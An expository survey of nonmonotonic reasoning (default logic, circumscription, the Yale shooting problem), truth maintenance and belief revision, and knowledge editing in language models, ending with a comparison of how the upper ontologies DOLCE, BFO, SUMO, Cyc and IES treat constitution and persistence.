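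Repairs like the one above can also leave a theory with no extension, as Reiter and Criscuolo (1981) noted in *On Interacting Defaults*. Reiter called a default normal if its justification is the same as its conclusion, and only a theory whose defaults are all normal is guaranteed an extension by that property. Suppose a host assumes that Ann will come to the picnic unless Bob does, that Bob will come unless Carol does, and that Carol will come unless Ann does. If the host guesses that only Ann comes, Carol's absence lets the second default add Bob. If the host guesses that Ann and Bob both come, the first default no longer supports Ann. Every other guess fails too, so these three reasonable-looking rules have no extension.

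### Two answers about Nixon

The standard example of a real conflict between defaults is the Nixon diamond. Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both. If the Quaker default applies first, Nixon is a pacifist, which contradicts the justification of the Republican default. If the Republican default applies first, the reverse happens. Neither default is more specific than the other, so there is no obvious way to resolve the conflict.

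Reiter thought of default reasoning as choosing one extension and reasoning within it until new information forces a change. This is credulous reasoning, and it allows either answer about Nixon. Sceptical reasoning accepts only what is true in every extension, so it gives no answer. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, preferred the sceptical definition. They didn't consider the missing answer a fault, since it is hard to see what else a logic could conclude from those facts. (This is Drew McDermott of Yale, not the John McDermott who built XCON.)

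Twenty unrelated people in Nixon's position would produce 2²⁰ extensions, or just over a million. A system that reasons credulously could conclude either that the person asleep at a picnic is indoors or that he is outdoors, while one that reasons sceptically would conclude neither.

McCarthy's alternative, circumscription, has no special inference rules. A knowledge engineer writes "every bird that is not abnormal flies" and adds that penguins are abnormal. A conclusion then follows if it is true in every minimal model, where a model is a complete way the world could be that makes every assertion true. A model is minimal if no other model removes any of its abnormalities without adding new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes this as a presumption that the situation is as free of oddities as our knowledge allows. Tweety therefore flies, unless something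 implies that he is abnormal. Nixon must be either an abnormal Quaker or an abnormal Republican, so there are two minimal models and again no conclusion.

### The gun that unloads itself

McCarthy hoped that circumscription would also solve the frame problem, which is how to represent what an event leaves unchanged. If John wakes up and then eats breakfast, he is still awake, but in classical logic someone has to write that down. They must also write that painting a box doesn't move it, and so on for nearly every combination of a fact and an event. With 1,000 facts and 100 kinds of event, that could mean almost 100,000 assertions. A single default seemed able to replace them all: facts stay true through an event unless something about the event is abnormal.

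Hanks and McDermott tested this idea on what became known as the Yale shooting problem. They wrote four assertions:

1. At the start, Fred is alive.
2. After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If someone shoots Fred with a loaded gun, he dies, and this is an abnormality: his being alive does not last through the event.
4. Every fact that is true before an event is still true after it, unless there is an abnormality.

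(Their paper leaves the victim unnamed, but later discussions called him Fred.) Someone loads the gun, waits for a while and then shoots. Nothing in the assertions suggests that waiting can change anything, so Fred should be dead. But there are two minimal models:

| Event | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Fred is alive, and the gun is loaded | Fred is alive, and the gun is loaded |
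| Wait | The gun stays loaded | The gun becomes unloaded |
| Shoot | Fred dies | Fred survives |
| Only abnormality | Fred's life does not last through the shot | The loading does not last through the wait |

We reach the intended model by working forward in time and assuming at each step that nothing abnormal happens. The gun stays loaded through the wait, so the shot must kill Fred. We reach the unintended model by starting at the end and assuming that Fred's survival is normal. The gun must then have been unloaded when someone fired it, so it must have become unloaded during the wait.

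Some abnormality is unavoidable, because Fred can't survive if the gun stays loaded. Each model has exactly one abnormality, and neither model's set of abnormalities is a subset of the other's, so both models are minimal. It therefore follows only that Fred is alive or dead after the shot.

Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in Reiter's default logic and in a nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had helped design. This surprised them because the example has only one default, applied to different facts and events, whereas the Nixon diamond has two defaults that plainly conflict. Someone could agree with all four assertions without noticing that they allow the gun to become unloaded on its own.

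### Repairs, and an argument about logic

People prefer the first model because they expect facts to last until something ends them. Yoav Shoham turned this into a rule that abnormalities should happen as late as possible. Lifschitz extended circumscription so that a knowledge engineer could prioritize avoiding earlier abnormalities. Both methods select the first model, in which Fred dies.

Hanks and McDermott were not impressed, and described circumscription axioms as "hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory". Circumscription had been attractive because one general principle was supposed to produce the right conclusions in any subject. Now someone had to know the right conclusions first and then design a special principle to obtain them.

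The new principle also had problems. Suppose a driver parks her car in the evening and finds it gone in the morning. The principle that abnormalities happen as late as possible implies that someone stole it just before she looked. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg later proposed a repair meant to handle both prediction and explanation, though they admitted that the shooting problem had already drawn so many responses that it was hard to imagine what another could contribute.

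In *A critique of pure reason* (1987), McDermott argued more broadly that much of human reasoning isn't deduction, or even close to it. He had previously been sympathetic to Patrick Hayes's 1978 proposal for an all-out effort to write common sense in first-order logic, the basic logic that Cyc later used, without worrying yet about the programs that would use it. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott, although the two had designed a nonmonotonic logic together. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought that McDermott had not gone far enough.

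McCarthy replied in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) that his group had already found two solutions to the shooting problem within a few months. He predicted that anyone who tried to replace logic would end up reintroducing most of it. But he conceded that nobody had yet succeeded in writing down what people know separately from how they use it, and that serious problems remained even in toy worlds.

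McCarthy was right that the shooting problem could be solved, but the solutions came after experts had examined four assertions in great detail, already knowing that Fred should die. In a knowledge base with a million assertions, most unintended models would go unnoticed until a program gave a strange answer.

### A search inside a search

Reasoning in nonmonotonic logics also turned out to be slow in the worst case. Even in classical propositional logic, which has "and", "or" and "not" but no "every" or "some", checking whether a conclusion follows can take exponentially long with every known method. Default logic adds another search, because a program may have to try many combinations of defaults and, for each one, solve classical problems to check whether the justifications are consistent. With 30 defaults there are about a billion combinations.

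Georg Gottlob and Jonathan Stillman independently showed in 1992 that deciding whether a default theory has any extension is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Deciding whether a statement is in at least one extension is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and deciding whether it is in all of them is Π₂ᵖ-complete. These classes are one level above those of the corresponding classical problems, and computer scientists generally believe that they are harder. *The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics* (Stillman 1992) showed that the last two questions are just as hard if every default is normal. *Propositional circumscription and extended closed-world reasoning are PI-P2-complete* (Eiter and Gottlob 1993) proved a matching result for circumscription.

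The result is a little ironic, because defaults were supposed to make reasoning easier. Cadoli, Donini and Schaerf (1996) argued in *Is intractability of nonmonotonic reasoning a real drawback?* that the difficulty arises partly because nonmonotonic logics can express a lot in few words. They proved that default logic and circumscription can represent some knowledge much more compactly than classical propositional logic can.

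These are also worst cases. A large knowledge base might contain thousands of defaults that never conflict, or conflicts that have nothing to do with the question. Restricting the language can also make reasoning easier. Thomas and Vollmer report that it becomes easy to determine whether an extension exists if the formulas contain only "and", without "or" or "not". But an engineer can't predict much about how slow reasoning will be from the number of assertions. One new default can connect conflicts that used to be separate, and then a question that took a second to answer may take hours.

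### Defaults in working systems

Answer set programming is probably the most successful descendant of these logics. Gelfond and Lifschitz published its basic definition in 1988. A programmer writes rules such as "*x* flies if *x* is a bird and the program cannot derive that *x* is abnormal". A solver then finds answer sets, which are sets of conclusions much like extensions. When the solver assumes an answer set, the rules produce the same set. The usual restrictions, such as a finite number of objects, let solvers use fast search methods developed for classical propositional logic.

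Having several answer sets is often an advantage. If the rules define a valid work schedule, each answer set is a possible schedule, and the solver can look for the cheapest. Siemens has used the method to configure railway safety equipment, a task much like XCON's, and an Italian seaport has used it to assemble teams of workers. In problems like these, people can state what counts as a solution, and the list of parts or workers is complete, so the closed world assumption is safe.

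Cyc's engine handled exceptions by comparing the arguments for and against a statement. The developers marked most assertions "default true" and kept "monotonically true" for those without exceptions. Two matching values covered false statements, and a fifth meant "unknown". If one argument used only assertions without exceptions, it won. Otherwise, the engine looked for an assertion that ranked one argument above the other, and if it found none, the answer was "unknown".

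Comparing arguments avoids searching through whole extensions, but it weakens the meaning of a default. In Reiter's logic, a default applies only if nothing in the entire theory implies the contrary. Cyc's engine was incomplete, so it could establish only that it had found no counterargument.

Defaults suit tax law unusually well, because legislators already write general rules followed by exceptions. Denis Merigoux and colleagues at Inria, a French computer science institute, designed the programming language Catala to follow this structure. Suppose a law sets a tax rate of 20 percent, with an exception of 10 percent for low earners and another of 15 percent for large families. If a taxpayer qualifies for both exceptions and the program doesn't specify which takes priority, it stops with an error instead of choosing a rate. This is the same kind of conflict as the Nixon diamond, but a lawyer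 can look for the answer in the law, and a legislature can supply one if it is missing. No comparable authority can settle conflicts between commonsense defaults, such as those about whether a sleeping person is indoors.

### A default or 95 percent

A system could instead store "birds fly" as a 0.95 probability that a given bird flies. Unlike a default, this records how common exceptions are. If each of ten steps in a chain of reasoning has a probability of 0.95 given the steps before it, the probability that all ten hold is about 0.60. A chain of ten defaults doesn't show this loss of certainty, so its last conclusion looks as secure as its first.

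Defaults also work badly when many small exceptions add up. *Conditioning on disjunctive knowledge* (Neufeld and Horton, 2013) discusses a form of the lottery paradox. Penguins are unusual birds because they don't fly, so a typical bird is not a penguin. But if every species is unusual in some way, a typical bird belongs to no species. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket loses by default. That gives 1,000 extensions, each with a different winner, so sceptical reasoning can't conclude that any particular ticket will lose, even though each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing.

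Neufeld and Horton found a similar problem with reasoning by cases. Suppose that at a picnic six people eat both the potato salad and the ham, and all six fall ill. Four others eat only the salad and four only the ham, and they all stay well. Sixty percent of the people who ate the salad fell ill, as did 60 percent of those who ate the ham. Reasoning by cases leads to the conclusion that someone who ate one or the other probably fell ill, though only 6 of those 14 people did, or 43 percent. Reiter's logic can avoid this mistake, because knowing that someone ate the salad or the ham doesn't satisfy the prerequisite of a default about salad or of one about ham. Neufeld and Horton showed that some other default logics can't avoid it.

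A weakness of probabilities is that the 0.95 probability that a bird flies doesn't determine the probability for a penguin, or for a bird that is young, injured or brown. A default still applies when a detail is added, unless something connects that detail with flying. With probabilities, someone has to say that colour makes no difference or supply another number. Twenty yes-or-no details have about a million combinations, and each could need its own probability. Bayesian networks reduce the number of probabilities needed by recording which variables directly affect which others, but a person or program still has to work out those connections.

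Some useful defaults are precautions rather than claims about what is usual. People who handle guns assume that every gun is loaded, even if most of the guns they pick up are not. A default can store that precaution directly, whereas a probability has to be combined with an estimate of the harm. But the default doesn't record that it is a precaution, so someone who finds "guns are loaded" next to "birds fly" in a knowledge base can't tell from the rules alone which one describes the usual case and which one is there to prevent an accident.

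## Truth maintenance and belief revision: withdrawing a belief and what rests on it

A program that reasons by default will sometimes have to withdraw a conclusion. If it has already drawn other conclusions from that one, it may have to withdraw some of them too. Nonmonotonic logics define which conclusions should remain after new information arrives, but not how a program can get from the old conclusions to the new ones without starting again.

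Jon Doyle designed a separate module for this job in his 1978 master's thesis at MIT, according to *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester 1990). He called it a truth maintenance system. The name is misleading, because the module only tracks which conclusions still have support and can't determine whether they are true. Doyle (1983) later called "reason maintenance system" a less deceptive name.

### In and out

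In the version Doyle published in 1979, the system gives each statement a node and stores the statement's justifications there. A justification lists nodes that must be "in" (currently accepted) and sometimes others that must be "out" (not currently accepted). A node is in if at least one of its justifications is valid. Being out is different from being false, so "the ham is safe" and "the ham is unsafe" can both be out if nobody has checked the ham.

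Suppose a host planning a picnic records five beliefs as nodes. Node 1 is the belief that the potato salad has been sitting out for three hours, which Bob reported. Bob later realizes he was looking at another bowl, so the host withdraws node 1.

| Node | Justification | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The salad has stood out for three hours | Premise, from Bob | In | Out |
| 2. The salad is perishable | Premise | In | In |
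| 3. The salad is unsafe | 1 and 2 are in | In | Out |
| 4. The host needs another dish | 3 is in | In | Out |
| 5. The salad goes on the table | 3 is out | Out | In |

The relabelling follows the justifications:

1. Node 1 has lost its only justification, so it goes out.
2. Node 3 needs both node 1 and node 2, so it goes out.
3. Node 4 needs node 3, so it goes out as well.
4. Node 5 needs node 3 to be out, so it comes in.

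Node 2 doesn't depend on Bob's report, so the system leaves it alone. The system also keeps the justifications, so if Ann confirms that the salad did stand out for three hours, it can restore the old labels without repeating any of the reasoning. But node 5 is in only because nobody has a reason to call the salad unsafe, and nobody has checked the right bowl.

Each justification can pass a separate check even when two beliefs support only each other, so Doyle required every chain of support to have a proper starting point. For example, if the knowledge base also contained a rule that any dish the host needs to replace is unsafe, nodes 3 and 4 would support each other. Without Doyle's requirement, both could stay in after Bob's report was withdrawn.

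A rule can have a node too. With such records, an engineer who found an unneeded repeater in an XCON configuration could have followed the justifications back more than 70 steps to the wrong cable length. The records would also have immediately shown the engineer who deleted the false rule about mayonnaise and raw egg that "the salad is perishable" had lost its support. However, no truth maintenance system could have supplied the missing fact that cooked potatoes spoil.

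Records of support also save work when a program is searching for a solution. In *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986), Johan de Kleer of Xerox's Palo Alto research center gave a small puzzle with three two-way choices. Trying every combination takes 24 time-consuming calculations. A program that undoes its latest choice whenever it reaches a contradiction needs 14, but de Kleer found that eight of these were easy to avoid. Some came from undoing a choice that had nothing to do with the contradiction, and others repeated results the program had already calculated and discarded.

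### Every set of assumptions at once

Doyle's system keeps one consistent set of beliefs at a time. If two assumptions conflict, it gives one up, even when a person would like to pursue both and compare the results. De Kleer also complained about certain loops, such as the three picnic guests who each come unless another one does. No labelling satisfies all three justifications, so a program that keeps correcting labels may never stop.

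His alternative was to store with each statement the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. Suppose that "*x* + *y* = 1" follows from assumptions {A, B} and also from {B, C, D}, while "*x* = 1" follows from {A, C} and also from {D, E}. The system has already found that A, B and E together lead to a contradiction. When the inference engine derives "*y* = 0" from the two equations, the system works out its support as follows:

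1. Combine each set for one equation with each set for the other. This gives {A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}.
2. Drop {A, B, C, D}, because A, B and C are already enough.
3. Drop {A, B, D, E}, because it contains the contradictory set {A, B, E}.

That leaves {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E}. Both sets contain assumption C, so "*y* = 0" has no support without it. The program can find this by checking the two sets, without relabeling anything.

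The number of sets could be a problem because it doubles with each added assumption. Five assumptions have 32 subsets, 20 have 1,048,576, and 1,000 have about 10³⁰¹. Contradictions eliminate many of them. If two of the 20 assumptions conflict, the system can rule out the 262,144 sets that contain both. If the 20 assumptions formed ten separate conflicting pairs, only 59,049 sets would remain. The system stores the conflicting pairs and never lists the sets they eliminate.

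De Kleer thought the method was practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because it is hard to construct a problem that forces the system to consider every subset. But it is fairly easy to construct one that forces it to consider too many. Suppose a conclusion needs 20 premises, and either of two assumptions could support each premise. Every way of choosing one assumption per premise is a separate minimal set that supports the conclusion, so there are 1,048,576 such sets.

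Permanently removing a justification also takes a lot of computation. If the justification had helped to show that some assumptions were contradictory, the system has to restore everything it discarded on that basis, which can affect every statement in the knowledge base. De Kleer advised attaching an extra assumption to any justification that someone might later want to withdraw, then rejecting that assumption to withdraw it. The engineer therefore has to guess in advance which inferences may turn out to be wrong.

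The method suited fault-finding in electronic circuits, where de Kleer's ideas about it began. His program LOCAL, part of the SOPHIE III system, predicted a circuit's voltages by assuming that each component worked. If a prediction that relies on components A and B turns out to be wrong, and so does one that relies on B and C, then either B is faulty or A and C both are. The program has to keep track of these incompatible explanations to choose the next measurement. De Kleer also reported that a later troubleshooter, built on the assumption-based system, could handle several faults at once.

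Builders of expert systems had more trouble. *(A)TMS in Expert Systems* (Paulokat 1992), which introduces a collection of workshop talks, describes great potential in theory but many practical problems in connecting truth maintenance systems to the programs that do the reasoning. Circuits are an easy case because the list of components is complete and each component supplies an obvious assumption. In a knowledge base about everyday life, somebody has to decide what counts as an assumption.

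### Two beliefs and a surprise

Philosophers approached the same problem by asking what makes a change of belief reasonable. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard account in 1985, usually called AGM after their initials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes AGM's starting point as a belief set *K*, which contains every logical consequence of its members. No person or program could write all of these down. The philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted the set as what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they have thought of it.

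AGM has three operations:

- Expansion, *K* + *p*, adds the statement *p* and its consequences and removes nothing.
- Contraction, *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p* and enough other statements that the rest no longer imply it.
- Revision, *K* ∗ *p*, adds *p* and removes whatever has to go to keep the result consistent.

The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

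To accept *p*, first give up the belief that *p* is false, and then add *p*.

Under the main postulates for revision, the revised belief set contains the new information and is consistent unless that information contradicts itself. It contains nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the new information together. If the new information doesn't conflict with the old beliefs, all the old beliefs remain. Logically equivalent statements of the new information produce the same revised set.

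The requirement to accept the news is the most controversial of these. If a guest makes an implausible claim about the ham, the listener shouldn't have to believe it. Makinson later proposed a version that protects certain core beliefs and rejects any news that conflicts with them.

Even when new information is reliable, the postulates don't determine which beliefs to give up. Suppose a knowledge base contains "the potato salad contains mayonnaise" and "if the potato salad contains mayonnaise, it contains raw egg", and a laboratory reports that the salad contains no raw egg. Someone could restore consistency by concluding that the salad has no mayonnaise, by concluding that mayonnaise doesn't always contain raw egg, or by giving up both statements.

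Counting the beliefs lost doesn't settle which ones to give up either. Suppose 20 dishes contain mayonnaise and the laboratory finds no raw egg in any of them. A program can give up the one rule that mayonnaise contains raw egg, or the 20 facts that these dishes contain mayonnaise. Both are minimal changes in AGM, because putting back any removed belief would restore the contradiction.

So something outside logic has to rank the beliefs. Gärdenfors called this ranking epistemic entrenchment and proposed giving up the least entrenched beliefs first. He thought laws of nature should generally be more entrenched than single facts, because they explain more. This is sensible for physics, but applying it to the rule about mayonnaise would mean rejecting a true fact about the salad to keep a false rule.

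His postulates also imply that any two beliefs are comparable. A program would need a record of whether "surgeons are doctors" is more or less entrenched than "grebes have small wings". Even with an efficient sorting method, ranking a million assertions takes nearly 20 million comparisons. At one a minute, that is roughly 150 person-years. Cyc's developers were wise to write such comparisons only where they expected a conflict.

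### George the shoplifter

The most disputed postulate for contraction is recovery, which requires that if someone gives up a belief and then adds it back, all their original beliefs return. This sounds harmless, because if you stop believing that you have a dollar in your pocket and then find it, you seem to regain all your original beliefs.

But suppose someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore that he is a criminal. They learn something that makes them give up the belief that he is a criminal, so they must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Then they learn that George is a shoplifter. By recovery, they must now believe again that he is a mass murderer.

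In classical logic, "if *p* then *q*" is true whenever *q* is true. Anyone who believes that George is a mass murderer is therefore committed to "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer", though nobody would think to write that down. Recovery requires this conditional to survive when the beliefs that George is a criminal and that he is a mass murderer are withdrawn. Learning that he has shoplifted then restores the belief that he is a mass murderer, because a shoplifter is a criminal.

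Logicians have tried to define contraction for belief sets without recovery. One version, severe withdrawal, avoids recovery but connects beliefs that should be independent. A scholar who believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but severe withdrawal rules out at least one of these options. The encyclopedia, last revised in July 2026, still lists finding a plausible contraction without recovery as an open problem for belief sets.

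The problem disappears if the program changes only the statements that someone entered, known as the belief base, and then works out the consequences. "If George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer" was never in the base. It followed from the belief about mass murder, so the program drops it when it drops that belief, just as node 4 went out with node 3.

Two belief bases can also have the same logical consequences but respond differently to new information. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, separately, that Ms. Smith will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy, and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. The same conclusions follow from both sets of beliefs. When both men learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, and Bob expects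 her not to.

Cyc's assertions and the rules of an expert system are both belief bases in this sense. Two such systems could give the same answer to every question today but different answers after the same correction. So an engineer who tests a knowledge base only by asking it questions can't tell how it will respond to a correction.

Revising a belief base can still be slow. Suppose a base contains 20 dishes, each with its own fact about an ingredient and its own rule that this ingredient contains nuts. A laboratory finds no nuts in any dish. For each dish, the program can drop either the fact or the rule, so there are again 1,048,576 ways to restore consistency with minimal losses. If the program keeps only the statements that survive in every one of these, it loses all 40. Otherwise it needs a ranking to choose among them. It also has to check whether each candidate is consistent, so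 revision has the same two layers of search as default logic.

### Lowering a probability instead

A system that stores probabilities doesn't have to choose a statement to delete. Take the salad again, and suppose that mayonnaise is the only possible source of raw egg. Before the laboratory's report, the program gives a probability of 0.95 that the salad contains mayonnaise and 0.90 that the rule about raw egg holds for it, and treats the two as independent. Bayes' rule removes the possibility that the report excludes and scales up the others:

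| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise, and the rule holds | 0.855 | 0 |
| Mayonnaise, but the rule fails | 0.095 | 0.66 |
| No mayonnaise, but the rule holds | 0.045 | 0.31 |
| No mayonnaise, and the rule fails | 0.005 | 0.03 |

The probability of mayonnaise falls from 0.95 to 0.66, and the probability of the rule falls from 0.90 to 0.31. The program can still use both beliefs.

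The initial probabilities serve the same purpose as the entrenchment ranking. If the program had started with 0.90 for mayonnaise and 0.95 for the rule, the results would have been reversed. Someone or something still has to supply these numbers, and a small difference between them can have a large effect.

Bayesian updating also doesn't solve the problem Doyle started with. Suppose the laboratory admits it tested the wrong dish. The program can't recover the old probabilities by multiplying the new ones, because the top row is now zero. It has to recalculate from the remaining evidence, so it needs a record of which evidence it used.

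The hardest part is working out which other beliefs the new probability affects. If the salad is less likely to contain mayonnaise, it may be less perishable, the guest with an egg allergy may be able to eat it, and the host may have been wrong about which jar was open. Even with a Bayesian network, calculating all these effects exactly can be very slow. A program that skips the calculation may lower the probability of mayonnaise and leave the beliefs that rested on it unchanged.

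### Editing a language model

Researchers can test language models for this kind of failure. A model has no list of statements and no stored justifications, so an engineer must alter its weights or put the new fact in the prompt to change one fact. RippleEdits, a benchmark by Roi Cohen and colleagues, tests whether the change reaches related facts. *Memory in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, reports that methods that edit weights directly averaged less than 50 percent on the benchmark in the original study.

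Newer methods haven't fixed this. *SUIT* (2025) introduces an editing method and compares it with two others on 100 edits from RippleEdits, all involving well-known people or things. The example questions below are invented and assume an edit stating that Bob is Ann's brother.

| What the test checks | Example question | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject | Who is Annie's brother? | 100% | 100% | 13% |
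| Logical consequence | Who is Bob's sister? | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| A further fact about the new answer | Where was Ann's brother born? | 48% | 50% | 26% |
| An indirect description of the subject | Who is the brother of the woman who made the potato salad? | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A different fact about the subject | How old is Ann? | 60% | 50% | 22% |

The paper calls SUIT strongly robust to ripple effects, which is generous given that SUIT got only about a quarter of the logical consequences right. The bottom row shows that an edit can also change too much. The zeros are harder to interpret because three methods got exactly the same score, which could be due to a peculiarity of those questions or of how the researchers scored them.

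*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the same benchmark to models that fill in missing words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. One model scored 0.33 on logical consequences and another scored 0.50. These scores come from only nine and eight successful edits respectively, so they show little beyond the fact that the problem also occurs in this kind of model.

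Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, got much further by retraining the model on documents that took the new fact for granted. They gave 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, including news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. They compared this with AlphaEdit and with the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts.

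Their tests used the fact only indirectly. For the cake example, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. Retraining and prompting usually made the responses fit the false fact, except when it was as blatantly false as an inverse cube law of gravity. AlphaEdit mostly failed to do so.

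The difference between retraining and prompting appeared when the researchers challenged the fact. They either told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, or had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted models often gave it up, while the retrained models usually kept it.

This is good evidence that changing one fact can change a model's related beliefs, but the model may not have worked out all the consequences itself. A language model generated the training documents from a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, and the description included some of the fact's implications. The researchers used such a description partly because a bare fact leaves too many consequences undecided. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of a year might change, or some other mechanism might keep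 it the same. Someone had to decide which beliefs to keep, as when ranking beliefs by entrenchment.

Retraining also makes a fact hard to withdraw, because removing it from the weights takes another round of training, while an engineer can simply delete a line from a prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches by training a model on documents with the fact placed in its prompt. The fact then has more influence than it would in an ordinary prompt, but the model still tends to abandon it when someone argues against it.

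Even retraining can leave a model inconsistent. After Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the inverse cube law, it used that law to solve physics problems. When they gave it a text containing the same law and asked it to find mistakes, it correctly marked the law as false. Doyle's system would have had one node for the law, labeled either in or out, and an engineer could have looked up which conclusions depended on it.

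## Upper ontologies: why Cyc, SUMO, DOLCE and BFO disagree

Doyle's records show which conclusions depend on a statement within one knowledge base. Combining two knowledge bases raises a more basic problem, which is that the same word can stand for different things in each. Suppose a museum's database lists a clay statue, and a conservation laboratory's database lists the clay it is made of. A program that combines them has to determine whether these are two records of one thing. If it gets this wrong, it may report two exhibits on one pedestal, or lose the fact that the clay is older than the statue.

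An upper ontology is meant to prevent such mistakes. It defines the most general terms, such as object, event, quality and time, and each team places its own terms under them. If both teams put "statue" under object and "exhibition" under event, a program can conclude that no statue is an exhibition, although neither team wrote that down.

This works best if both teams use the same upper ontology, but there are many. Besides Cyc's, the best known include SUMO (Suggested Upper Merged Ontology), DOLCE (Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering) and BFO (Basic Formal Ontology). All three date from the early 2000s.

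### One thing on the shelf, or two

A sculptor buys a lump of clay on Monday, makes a statue from it on Tuesday and flattens the statue on Thursday. On Wednesday, the statue and the clay are either one thing or two things in the same place.

In DOLCE, it held two. Borgo, Ferrario and colleagues (2023), in *DOLCE*, point out that the matter exists before the statue and can survive its destruction, and that only the statue needs a sculptor in order to exist. They connect the two with a relation called constitution. *K*(*x*, *y*, *t*) means that *x* constitutes *y* at time *t*, and one of its axioms is:

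$$K(x,y,t) \rightarrow \neg K(y,x,t)$$

Constitution is asymmetric by axiom, so if the clay constitutes the statue, the statue doesn't constitute the clay. If they were the same thing, that thing would both constitute itself and not constitute itself. So nothing can constitute itself, and the clay and the statue must be two things.

An engineer using DOLCE can therefore record that the statue lasted two days and the clay lasted longer. But in DOLCE, each physical quality belongs to exactly one thing, so if the clay weighs five kilograms, the statue has a separate weight of five kilograms. A program that adds up the weights of all the physical things on the shelf will get ten kilograms instead of five.

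BFO, by contrast, has no relation such as "made of", as Otte, Beverley and Ruttenberg (2021) explain in *Basic Formal Ontology*. In their example, a wooden table is a portion of wood that has the function of a table for a while. When someone demolishes the table, the wood loses that function and stops being a table, but it still exists. In the same way, the sculptor's clay would be a statue until Thursday. This avoids counting any weight twice, but an engineer has to rewrite "the statue no longer exists" as "the clay is no longer a statue".

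Before the demolition, someone replaces one of the table's legs. In BFO, the portion of wood is the same thing as before, with a different leg as one of its parts. In DOLCE, the table is the same, but a different portion of wood now constitutes it.

We can compare these two systems closely because the developers of both worked through the table example for a journal special issue. *Foundational ontologies in action*, the editorial for that issue, lists seven participating systems, and neither SUMO nor Cyc is among them.

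SUMO has a relation called "material" that links an object to a kind of substance. An engineer can use it to record that a statue is made of clay without mentioning any particular lump, so she doesn't have to decide whether the statue and the lump are one object or two. She will have to decide if she also wants to record where someone dug up the lump.

Lenat and colleagues wrote several microtheories to cover the common cases of substances and of time, rather than look for a single theory of either, since philosophers had already been looking for four thousand years. A context for art history could then treat the statue and the clay as two things, while a context for shipping could treat them as one.

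Borgo and colleagues describe an alternative in DOLCE that treats "table" as a role an object plays for a time, which is much closer to BFO's treatment. They leave the engineer to decide whether being a table is essential to the object. Two teams could therefore both adopt DOLCE and still disagree about how many things were on the shelf.

### Ann at the meeting

Ann attends a meeting from two o'clock to three. At half past two, half of the meeting is over, but all of Ann is in the room.

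BFO and DOLCE both follow the ordinary view that a person is wholly present at every moment of her life, while a meeting has earlier and later parts. SUMO similarly separates objects from processes and classes people as objects. Cyc has several models of time, each in its own context, so how it represents a person can again depend on the context.

The Information Exchange Standard (IES), an ontology used by the UK's Ministry of Defence, does not make the division. *Comparing Information Exchange Standard and Basic Formal Ontology Design Patterns* (Bailey, Beverley and colleagues) explains that in IES a person extends through time just as a meeting does. Ann stretches from her birth to her death, and Ann at nine and Ann at forty are different parts of her. IES also treats two things that occupy exactly the same region of space and time as the same thing.

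| System | Are the statue and the clay one thing? | Is a person wholly present at each moment? |
|---|---|---|
| DOLCE | No, the clay constitutes the statue | Yes |
| BFO | Yes, the clay is a statue for a time | Yes |
| SUMO | An engineer can record the material without deciding | People are objects, as opposed to processes |
| Cyc | Can depend on the context | Can depend on the context |
| IES | Only if they begin and end together | No |

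Both views of Ann can represent that she has grown. In BFO or DOLCE, an engineer records one person whose height has different values at different times. In IES, the engineer can attach each height to a different temporal part of Ann.

The difference causes more trouble when someone translates between the systems. In BFO, Ann participates in the meeting but is not part of it. In IES, the hour of Ann's life she spends there is part of the meeting, and the meeting is the sum of such parts. If a program simply replaces "participates in" with "is part of", it will make all of Ann, including her childhood, part of a one-hour meeting.

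BFO and DOLCE also disagree about events, though they agree about people. Suppose a man walks, speeds up and then runs. DOLCE treats speed as a quality of the movement. In BFO, a process can't change because it is itself a change, so Otte and colleagues divide the movement into an act of walking, an act of accelerating and an act of running. Bailey and colleagues give the example of a turbulent flight. Some ontologies can store turbulence as a property of the flight, but in others it has to belong to something else, such as the aircraft or the air.

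### What each team wanted to describe

BFO's developers want its categories to describe reality rather than people's words or concepts, and they expect to revise it as science changes. DOLCE's developers want to describe the categories people already use in language, thought and social life. People say a statue is gone but the clay is still there, which is a good reason for DOLCE to include the statue and the clay as separate things.

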